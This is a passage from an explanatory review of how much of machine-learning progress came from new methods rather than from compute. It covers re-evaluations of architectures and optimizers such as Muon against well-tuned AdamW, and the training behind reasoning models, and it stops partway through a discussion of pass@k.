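Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent networks: the Recurrent Highway Network, which people had designed, and the NAS cell, which was the best of thousands of candidates tried by a computer program. They gave all three the same protections against memorising the training text and let an automatic tuner choose six or seven settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The table gives the perplexity of models with 24 to 28 million parameters on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

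| Network | Earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

In the published results, the NAS cell was 5 points better than the LSTM. Tuning and some minor changes to the network improved the LSTM by almost 11 points, which put it ahead. Melis and colleagues estimated that a difference of 1 point was too large to be noise. They think the Recurrent Highway Network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid while developing a method. The LSTM's lead over the NAS cell grew from 1.4 points on Penn Treebank to 3.9 on a second collection of text, perhaps because the program had selected the cell's design for Penn Treebank.

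Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did the same for generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each of seven versions on four image collections, then retrained each version 50 times with its best settings. They found that no version consistently beat the original, and that a worse method with a large tuning budget could outperform a better one with a small budget.

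The paper's own table is less discouraging. One newer version, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average score than the original on all four collections. On faces it averaged 41.3 against the original's 55.0, where lower is better. A refinement of it scored 30.0 on faces but was the worst of the seven methods on handwritten digits. So no method was best on all four collections, which is a weaker conclusion than that the methods were equally good.

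In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together, so that people can search for pictures or match faces. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of a training method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the old method's low scores to a 2016 paper, whose code compared only half as many pairs of images as there were images in a batch. For a batch of 32, that is 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Later papers kept citing the low scores instead of running the old method properly. Other papers compared methods built on different networks, although one of those networks scored 7.6 points higher than the other on a bird dataset before any metric learning.

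Musgrave and colleagues tuned 13 training methods from 2006 to 2019, using 50 rounds of automatic search for each without the test images, and averaged ten final runs per method. The 2006 method found the right kind of bird most often, 68.1% of the time. It trailed the best newer method by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 points on products. Methods had improved somewhat in 13 years, but far less than the papers claimed.

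### Architecture search against random choice

Architecture search is an early form of automated AI research, in which a program proposes network designs, tests them, and uses the results to propose better ones. The obvious baseline is to pick designs at random. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found that a random search that abandoned weak candidates early did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard tests. If random choices work that well, much of the credit belongs to the people who decided which designs the program could choose from.

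Both tests were small. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on ImageNet, with networks that all had to run at about the same speed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Number of possible designs | Average random design | Best of 50 random designs | Architecture search |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^21 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
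| About 10^28 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| About 10^43 | 71.7 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

One search took about as much compute as testing 15 to 30 random designs, so it beat a baseline that used more compute, and its lead was larger in the bigger sets of designs. However, known networks from the same sets, some of them found by earlier searches, already scored 76.2 to 76.5, so the search produced designs little better than existing ones. Bender and colleagues also concluded that the reported gains of two networks from earlier searches came partly from better training settings and partly from better architecture.

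### Changes to the Transformer

By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase at Google and compared them with a 223-million-parameter Transformer. Most made no meaningful difference. The exceptions were mainly small changes, such as SwiGLU and a simpler way of rescaling the numbers between layers, and designs that used more parameters or more computation, such as mixture-of-experts layers. Some other successful changes came from people who had worked in the same codebase, so part of the benefit may have come from default settings already tuned to suit their methods.

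This experiment could be unfair to the new methods, because Narang and colleagues gave nearly all of them the same settings as the ordinary Transformer. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.18. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

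Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 changes to the Transformer, most of them more recent, in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same text with the same settings and averaged its scores on 12 tests. Three runs of the ordinary Transformer averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

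Testing many methods also raises the risk of a false gain. If none of the 19 changes had any effect, but each had a 5% chance of appearing to, the chance of at least one false result would be 62% (1 − 0.95^19). Zhao and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, and only two changes passed. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, added 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its numbers, added 0.7 points, but training with it failed in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

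A strict threshold can also reject small but real gains. Seven changes that looked promising at the smaller size completed training at the larger one, and all seven beat the ordinary Transformer there by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though six had missed the threshold. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger ordinary Transformer only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven look good. But if scores vary as little as they do in the smaller models, that run would have to be more than four standard deviations too low. Several of these changes probably help a little.

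### Old image networks with new training

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision until Transformers began to overtake them around 2020. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) applied a modern training procedure to ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, without changing its architecture. The retrained network reached 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet without extra data or a teacher model. A new network with the same accuracy would look like an advance over ResNet-50's old published score, but would only match the retrained ResNet-50.

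*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents a convolutional network that competes with the leading vision Transformers of the time. The design is new, but researchers had already studied many of its features separately over the previous decade. Its performance shows that older convolutional networks were held back by something other than convolution.

*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the Transformer has an advantage that appears only with very large datasets. The Google DeepMind team trained convolutional networks on a huge collection of labelled images, with compute budgets that varied by a factor of 275. The networks matched the published results of vision Transformers that had used similar amounts of compute, and the best one reached 90.4% on ImageNet. The team did not retrain the Transformers, so a better-tuned Transformer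 might still have won, but the result does not support the idea that convolution stops working at scale.

### Weak baselines in 2026

Newer fields have the same problem. The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations, which researchers use to train networks that predict, for example, how a fluid will move. It includes baseline scores, meant as illustrations, from models trained for at most 12 hours each with little or no tuning. Other researchers later used those scores as the standard to beat.

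In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) tried a few dozen configurations per dataset for one of the published designs, again with 12 hours per run. Their models received only one previous moment of each simulation as input, while the published baselines had received up to four. Their models still beat both published versions of the design on 15 of 17 tasks. The error fell more than 75-fold on one task but barely changed on several others. The team ran each chosen configuration only once, so the small differences are unreliable, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the largest ones.

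On one task, predicting sound waves in a maze, tuning and extra time reversed the ranking. Tuning cut the network's error 22-fold, but the error was still higher than that of the best published convolutional baseline. With 36 hours and a new search, the error had fallen 104-fold from its original level, to less than a third of the baseline's. The published table was therefore not enough to determine which architecture was better, and neither is the new result, because nobody had given the convolutional network the same tuning or extra time.

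The number of proposed language model architectures makes fair testing harder. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,919 papers on architecture in the three years to October 2026, almost three a day. If all the proposed ideas were worthless but each had a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, about 146 would still seem to work. Universities and independent researchers, who often can't afford large tests, wrote about a third of the papers but received less than 10% of the citations.

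Wang and colleagues offer a public, two-phase testing procedure. Researchers first train the new design and a baseline on the same data at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and compare their scaling curves. They can reuse the baseline's settings or use more compute to search for new ones. They then train a billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, plus 10 billion tokens of long documents, and test it broadly.

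The team's trials show why these precautions matter. The team trained one design with 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Before the last part of training, when the learning rate falls, the combination that eventually finished last was in first place, and the eventual winner was eighth. If the team had stopped at that point to save compute, it would have chosen the worst combination. The whole search used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, 11 times as much as one complete training run with the chosen settings.

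### Transformers and hybrids

Many developers now combine attention with recurrent layers. *ArchSpace* uses one such hybrid as a baseline, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, in which three of every four layers are recurrent. Its other baseline follows the Transformer OLMo3, in which three of every four layers attend only to nearby tokens. Wang and colleagues tuned both designs at the five budgets, then trained two larger models of each.

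Among these larger models, the Transformer reached a loss of 2.613 with 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP. Interpolating between the two hybrids suggests that a hybrid would need roughly 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.3. This agrees in direction with the xLSTM experiments, but the gain is far smaller than the Transformer's gain over the old LSTM.

The billion-parameter models appear to show a bigger difference. After both stages of training, the hybrid scored 46.3 on the main tests and the Transformer scored 40.5. But Wang and colleagues tuned only the hybrid and reused its settings for the Transformer, which also received about 16% less compute. Before training on long documents, the hybrid's loss varied by 0.024 across the 11 combinations of settings, almost half of its 0.050 lead over the Transformer. Wang and colleagues sensibly don't rank the two designs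 on these results, but a reader who copied the scores into a new paper would repeat the mistake that Musgrave and colleagues found.

### What survived, and why

Some architectural changes did improve results in these comparisons. The Transformer kept its advantage over the LSTM when Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rates of both. Mixture-of-experts layers were among the clearest improvements in the tests by Narang and colleagues. The best version had a final loss of 1.76, against 1.84 for the ordinary Transformer, and used only about 5% more arithmetic.

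Residual connections have also remained in use. They add a layer's input to its output, so the signal used in training can pass back through many layers without fading. ResNet introduced them to convolutional networks in 2015, and Transformers use them too. Zhao and colleagues tried four alternatives and found that none was an improvement and three were clearly worse, although one of those three was only partly implemented.

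These ideas probably lasted because each removed a major limit on what a network could do with more compute. Their benefits are much larger than the noise between runs and appear across many datasets and settings. Most of the failed changes adjusted a formula inside a design that already used these ideas.

Small changes that succeed also become part of the baseline. SwiGLU did well in the 2021 tests, and by 2026 the ordinary Transformer that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison included it. A new proposal therefore has to improve on a baseline that already contains earlier successes, so a low success rate is less damning than it seems.

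Architecture can still matter when a reported gain turns out to be false. Melis and colleagues compared three closely related recurrent networks, while Lucic and colleagues used nearly the same networks throughout and varied the training method, so the similar results they found among good designs are little evidence about bad ones. In the tests by Bender and colleagues, the average random design scored up to five points below the one found by search. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual attention weights with a simpler function, the average score fell by 16 points, although the model's loss was only 2.4% worse.

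These studies suggest that much of the published research on architecture contributed little to progress. They don't reduce the statistical estimates of algorithmic progress, because those are based on the performance of finished models, not on papers' claims about each idea. The two kinds of evidence are consistent if a few changes, along with better data and training recipes, produced most of the measured gains.

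### Two objections to equal tuning

Comparing methods only after equal tuning can hide the advantage of needing less tuning. If one method works with default settings and another needs 1,000 trials to match it, the first is more useful, especially for very large models, which few developers can train many times. Lucic and colleagues accept that having fewer settings to tune is a fair advantage, and Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without much tuning. One solution is to report each method's expected score at each tuning budget. A method that wins after five trials and ties after 500 saves compute, even if it doesn't raise the best achievable score.

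The other objection is that small tests can miss methods that win only at scale. The best change at 3 billion parameters had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. Much of that reshuffling could be noise, because each change was run only once at the larger size. HybridNorm is a clearer case of a result changing with scale, but in the opposite direction, since it passed the small test and failed the larger one. Comparing scaling curves, as *ArchSpace* proposes, can reveal an advantage that grows within the tested range, but cannot rule out one that first appears at 10^24 FLOP.

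AI companies can afford to test at such scales. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the companies rarely report which ideas they tried and abandoned, or why. Some changes that failed in public tests may have succeeded in private ones, and the companies may have rejected many others unknown to outsiders.

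## New optimizers compared with well-tuned AdamW

Research on optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights, has the same problem with weak baselines. Researchers have often claimed that their new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice for most of the past decade. In careful tests, researchers have since found that much of that gain came from poor tuning of AdamW. But one family of new optimizers does seem to be better, and developers have used one of them, Muon, to train models with more than a trillion parameters.

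The complaint about tuning is old. Schmidt and colleagues (2021) re-tested then-current optimizers and found that the best choice depended on the task, and that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups. Nado and colleagues (2021) showed that ordinary momentum and Adam, AdamW's predecessor, could match two optimizers designed for very large batches.

### How AdamW changes a weight

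The simplest optimizer, SGD, subtracts from each weight its gradient g (how steeply the error rises with that weight) times the learning rate η. This works badly when some weights have gradients thousands of times larger than others, because no single learning rate suits them all. AdamW therefore keeps two running averages for every weight w:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

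The first average, m, is the momentum, which smooths out noise in the gradient. The second, v, tracks the gradient's typical squared size. Dividing m by √v puts all weights on the same scale, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step by an amount that depends on λ. (Both averages start at zero, so AdamW also scales them up early in training.)

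If η is 0.001 and there is no weight decay, a weight whose gradient is always 0.01 moves by about 0.001 per step, and so does a weight whose gradient is always 10. If a weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, m stays close to zero while √v is about 1, so with the usual β₁ of 0.9 the weight moves back and forth only about 5% as far per step.

AdamW's two averages take up about 8 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters, which is usually more than the weights need (Ranganath, 2026, *Navigating LLM Valley*).

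### Treating a layer as a matrix

AdamW adjusts each weight separately, but the weights in a layer form a matrix, and so do their gradients. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength (its singular value). If a gradient has three patterns with strengths of 100, 10 and 1, an update proportional to it mostly follows the first pattern. Muon smooths the gradient with momentum, then uses a short series of matrix multiplications to set all the strengths to about 1, so the layer also learns from the weaker patterns. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it doesn't store v, the running average of squared gradients.

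Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimizer, keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix. Its update is L^(−1/4)·G·R^(−1/4), which evens out the strengths of the update's different directions more gradually. SOAP uses L and R to find a better set of axes, runs Adam along them, and converts the result back to the original axes. Both need more memory than AdamW.

If Shampoo uses only the current gradient instead of running averages, its formula sets every strength to exactly 1. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, credit this algebra as the insight behind Muon. That is some evidence against the search claim, although it took many experiments to establish how much better Muon was.

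### Eleven optimizers, tuned one setting at a time

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. The first version came out in September 2025 and the revised one in October 2026. The paper compares eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The Chinchilla amount of training text is about 20 tokens per parameter, and each model trained on one to eight times that amount.

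Many papers had copied the settings for their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe. For a 100-million-parameter model, tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

The team tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, trying a range of values and keeping a new one if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For AdamW, they searched eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. After six full searches, they re-tuned only the settings whose best values changed with the size of the model or the amount of text. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best values from the smaller models. One full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the predicted values.

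Speedup here compares the number of tokens each optimizer needs to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

| Optimizer | Kind | Claimed speedup | Speedup over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Matrix | 2 | 1.3–1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| SOAP | Matrix | 1.4 | 1.3–1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
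| MARS and Cautious AdamW | Per-parameter | 2 | Under 1.2 on average |
| Sophia | Per-parameter | 2 | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |

SOAP's inventors tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claim came closest to the measured result. Sophia's inventors also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low.

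The remaining speedup had no visible effect on the largest models' abilities. When trained on eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, they averaged 67.2% across ten tests with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon.

Comparing optimizers at the same settings isn't fair, because even similar optimizers can need very different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, which a computer search had discovered, and about 0.1 for AdamW. In one experiment, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over MARS. Comparing optimizers before training ends is also misleading, as it was in the *ArchSpace* trials, because their loss curves sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

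A small tuning error can create or hide a new optimizer's whole advantage. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to about a 40% change in compute.

### Why another benchmark ranks them differently

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned each method carefully, training 2,900 models in about 30,000 hours of chip time. But in their largest ordinary models, with 720 million parameters, MARS and AdEMAMix performed best, ahead of Muon and SOAP. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW. Wen and colleagues had found MARS slower than the matrix-based optimizers and had not tested AdEMAMix.

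Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. A gradient computed from a batch is a noisy estimate, and the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients from 16,000-token batches have about 25 times the noise variance of gradients from 400,000-token batches. MARS and AdEMAMix reduce noise by averaging gradients, so they should have the greatest advantage when batches are small.

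This explanation fits only some of the results. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved a lot with larger ones. It was also among the best optimizers at 720 million parameters, with batches of a million tokens. Tuning may explain more of the disagreement at that size. Wen and colleagues found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 were best for models of a similar size, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for the parts of the network that Muon doesn't train.

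### One configuration for nine tasks

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark, measures how long an optimizer takes to train a network to a target score on fixed hardware. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports AlgoPerf's September 2026 results for 13 submissions, some of them different implementations of the same optimizer. The nine tasks include language modelling, translation, speech recognition and reconstructing MRI scans. Each submission had to use the same configuration for all nine tasks, except for the batch size.

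Schedule-Free AdamW won, reaching the target on six tasks. It averages the weights over the course of training, so nobody has to plan how the learning rate will fall. The runner-up was entered as AdEMAMix but was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. It introduced its extra momentum gradually over 500,000 steps, and no task was expected to take more than about 113,000, so the extra momentum hardly came into effect. A version of AdEMAMix that did use the extra momentum came twelfth.

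The better of two Muon submissions came sixth. It narrowly missed several targets, and submissions get no credit for a target they miss. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, it rose to first place.

They also tried 100 configurations each of Muon and NAdamW, a slight variation on AdamW. With the best configuration for each task, Muon did better, with an average speed score of 1.97 compared with NAdamW's 1.51. Muon did slightly worse when a single configuration was used for all tasks, scoring 0.93 to NAdamW's 0.99.

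Tuning also explains most of the difference between the two Muon submissions. The better one used a different programming framework, divided Muon's extra calculations among the chips, and had better hyperparameters. Together these changes raised the score from 0.28 to 0.42, and the hyperparameters contributed about four-fifths of the increase.

Muon's extra calculations matter when researchers compare optimizers by training time instead of tokens. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which tested small models, Muon trained image classifiers faster, but AdamW trained language models faster because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues say a good implementation can keep the extra work below 10%. But *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the same problem in much larger models, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had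 a lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

### Does Muon's advantage shrink in larger models?

Wen and colleagues predicted from their results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Later work suggests that Muon's decline relative to AdamW came at least partly from how researchers set its hyperparameters.

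Qiu and colleagues derived rules for adjusting each optimizer's learning rate as a network grows, and found that weight decay should fall in inverse proportion to the network's width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team instead scaled Muon's settings the way that suits AdamW, its advantage fell below 1.1 in the largest model. Wen and colleagues may have seen the advantage shrink because they adjusted only Muon's learning rate for their largest models, after its other settings had seemed to matter little in the smaller ones. The 1.4 figure has limits, since Qiu and colleagues tuned extensively only at the smallest size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and left Muon's extra calculations out of the compute count.

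*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, also points to weight decay. In many layers of a modern network, doubling all the weights barely changes the output, so only their relative sizes matter. How fast these change depends on the size of each update compared with the size of the whole weight matrix. Weight decay affects that speed only indirectly, by stopping the matrix from growing. The paper's method, Hyperball, fixes the sizes of both the matrix and the update. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, it raised Muon's speedup over AdamW from about 1.1 times to between 1.2 and 1.3 times, and the gain grew with longer training.

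The gap looks larger still in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), which reports losses for models of the same size trained on the original benchmark's mixture of text. With the Chinchilla amount of text, the loss was 2.895 for Muon and 2.943 for AdamW. AdamW's loss fell to 2.801 with eight times as much text, which suggests it would have needed nearly twice the text to match Muon. But the paper is about changing optimizers between stages of training, so it is weaker evidence on the size of the gap than a benchmark built around tuning.

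Comparisons between versions of Muon need well-tuned baselines too. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a version that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, the new one was 1.52 times as efficient as ordinary Muon. After Xin tuned both, it was 1.03 times as efficient. The remaining difference in loss grew by about 40% as the models became eight times larger. However, the largest model used only 15 million parameters per token, and Xin ran each setting just once at the larger sizes.

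### Muon in the largest models

The best large comparison is Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which trained two mixture-of-experts models with each optimizer, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP per run. The smaller had 30 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the larger had 72 billion and trained on 1 trillion. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | 30 billion, AdamW | 30 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon with double batch |
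|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common-sense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon usually did better than AdamW and had a lower training loss, so its advantage had not disappeared at this scale. Khona and colleagues didn't tune the two optimizers separately. They chose Muon's learning rate so that its updates would be about as large as AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect, so better tuning might have helped Muon further.

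Muon's tolerance for large batches may matter more than its lower token use. With larger batches, more chips can share the work, and the model needs fewer sequential updates to get through the same text. In Nvidia's tests, Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. A benchmark that counts only tokens would not measure this benefit.

Developers of the largest open models have mostly switched from AdamW to Muon. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token, on 15.5 trillion tokens. This took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 60 times as much as either Nvidia run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained mainly with Muon, which DeepSeek chose because it converged faster and was more stable. DeepSeek-V3 had used AdamW. Xin also lists Microsoft's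 MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, among the models trained with Muon. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), Muon has become the main optimizer for leading open mixture-of-experts models with published recipes.

These decisions show that developers expected Muon to be worth the trouble, but they don't show how much compute it saved. Measuring that would require training a second model of the same size with well-tuned AdamW, which few companies would pay for. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to a network made of many small matrices, and partly to software that happened to store them in a way that suited Muon. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 still uses AdamW for the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

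### What a lasting 10% is worth

If the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, a lasting 1.1-fold speedup is equivalent to about 25 days of that growth. A 1.4-fold speedup is equivalent to about three months, and the twofold speedup originally claimed is equivalent to about six. Even a 1.1-fold speedup would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run, far more than it costs to tune an optimizer on small models.

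These results support the input claim, because years of research on replacing AdamW have produced a gain that a few months of extra spending on compute could match. It would take about 15 improvements of 10% to equal one year's growth in compute, even if their gains didn't overlap. The argument for a larger effect is that Muon can use bigger batches, which lets developers use more chips at once.

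## Whether reasoning models were a new idea or more compute

A change in post-training brought a much larger gain than any new optimizer. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on mathematics and science tests, with little extra training compute. This makes o1 the hardest recent case to reconcile with the claim that progress came from scaled inputs.

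### How the training works

Developers start with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) describes it as a loop with three steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each with its own reasoning.
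2. The checking program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program changes the weights so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

A widely used version, GRPO, compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a right answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a crucial step or an unnecessary one. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), the method has difficulty assigning credit because it gives a single reward at the end.

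If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. With groups of 16, a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will have at least one success in about 15% of groups. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to about one group in 600.

A Transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. If longer reasoning leads to right answers more often, rewarding right answers during training makes longer reasoning more common, so people don't have to write the reasoning themselves.

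Reasoning models use extra compute both during training and when they answer questions, which is called inference-time compute. During training, the model writes those sample answers, which *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) identifies as a major part of the cost. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised total training compute by about a third, but another tenfold increase would have more than tripled it. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

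### A tenfold gain, and where it came from

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), estimates the size of the gain by calculating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg based the calculation on an S-shaped curve fitted to the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Other tests and a pair of Anthropic models gave estimates between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of around 10. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models most likely used under 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

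These estimates are rough because they rest on few models and on guesses about which base model each was built from. The gain also varies by task. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. The gains were large in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Questions with easily checked answers are overrepresented in benchmarks, so benchmark scores may exaggerate how much reasoning helps with ordinary work.

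Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and compared the newer model with its extended thinking on and off. They found that training and longer answers each contributed roughly half of the compute-equivalent gain. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as the older model even with extended thinking off, so some of the benefit they attributed to training came from longer answers.

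Comparing the two models at equal output length avoids this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Extending that trend down to the older model's output length shows how much training alone added.

| Test | Points gained at equal length | Further points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
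| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. The last row is the least reliable, because a straight-line trend cannot hold near a score of zero. All three rows depend on a single pair of models.

Even so, the table supports the sceptics' view that much of the gain came from spending more compute. But the model had to learn from training how to use the extra tokens. As with compute and algorithms in the statistical studies, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the training and the extra tokens.

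### Method changes that move the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find out how performance grows with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. For a given model and set of problems, they fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is its starting score. A is the highest score the model can approach, M is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe, the model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times M and 99% at nine times M, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

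Some changes in method raise the ceiling. In a model with 8 billion parameters, doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. By the fitted curves, no amount of compute would bring the old version above 0.52, so the compute-equivalent gain beyond that point is infinite. A better loss function, longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling. Keeping the chips busy by generating new answers while training on earlier ones mostly saved compute.

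These gains overlapped. The final recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods, and the team tested it by reverting one choice at a time. Most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with the rest of the recipe in place, though it still helped a larger one. The base model mattered a great deal. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

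### New ability, or better use of old ability?

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning because it can solve new problems, or because it more often produces solutions it could already find occasionally. Researchers try to tell these two explanations apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

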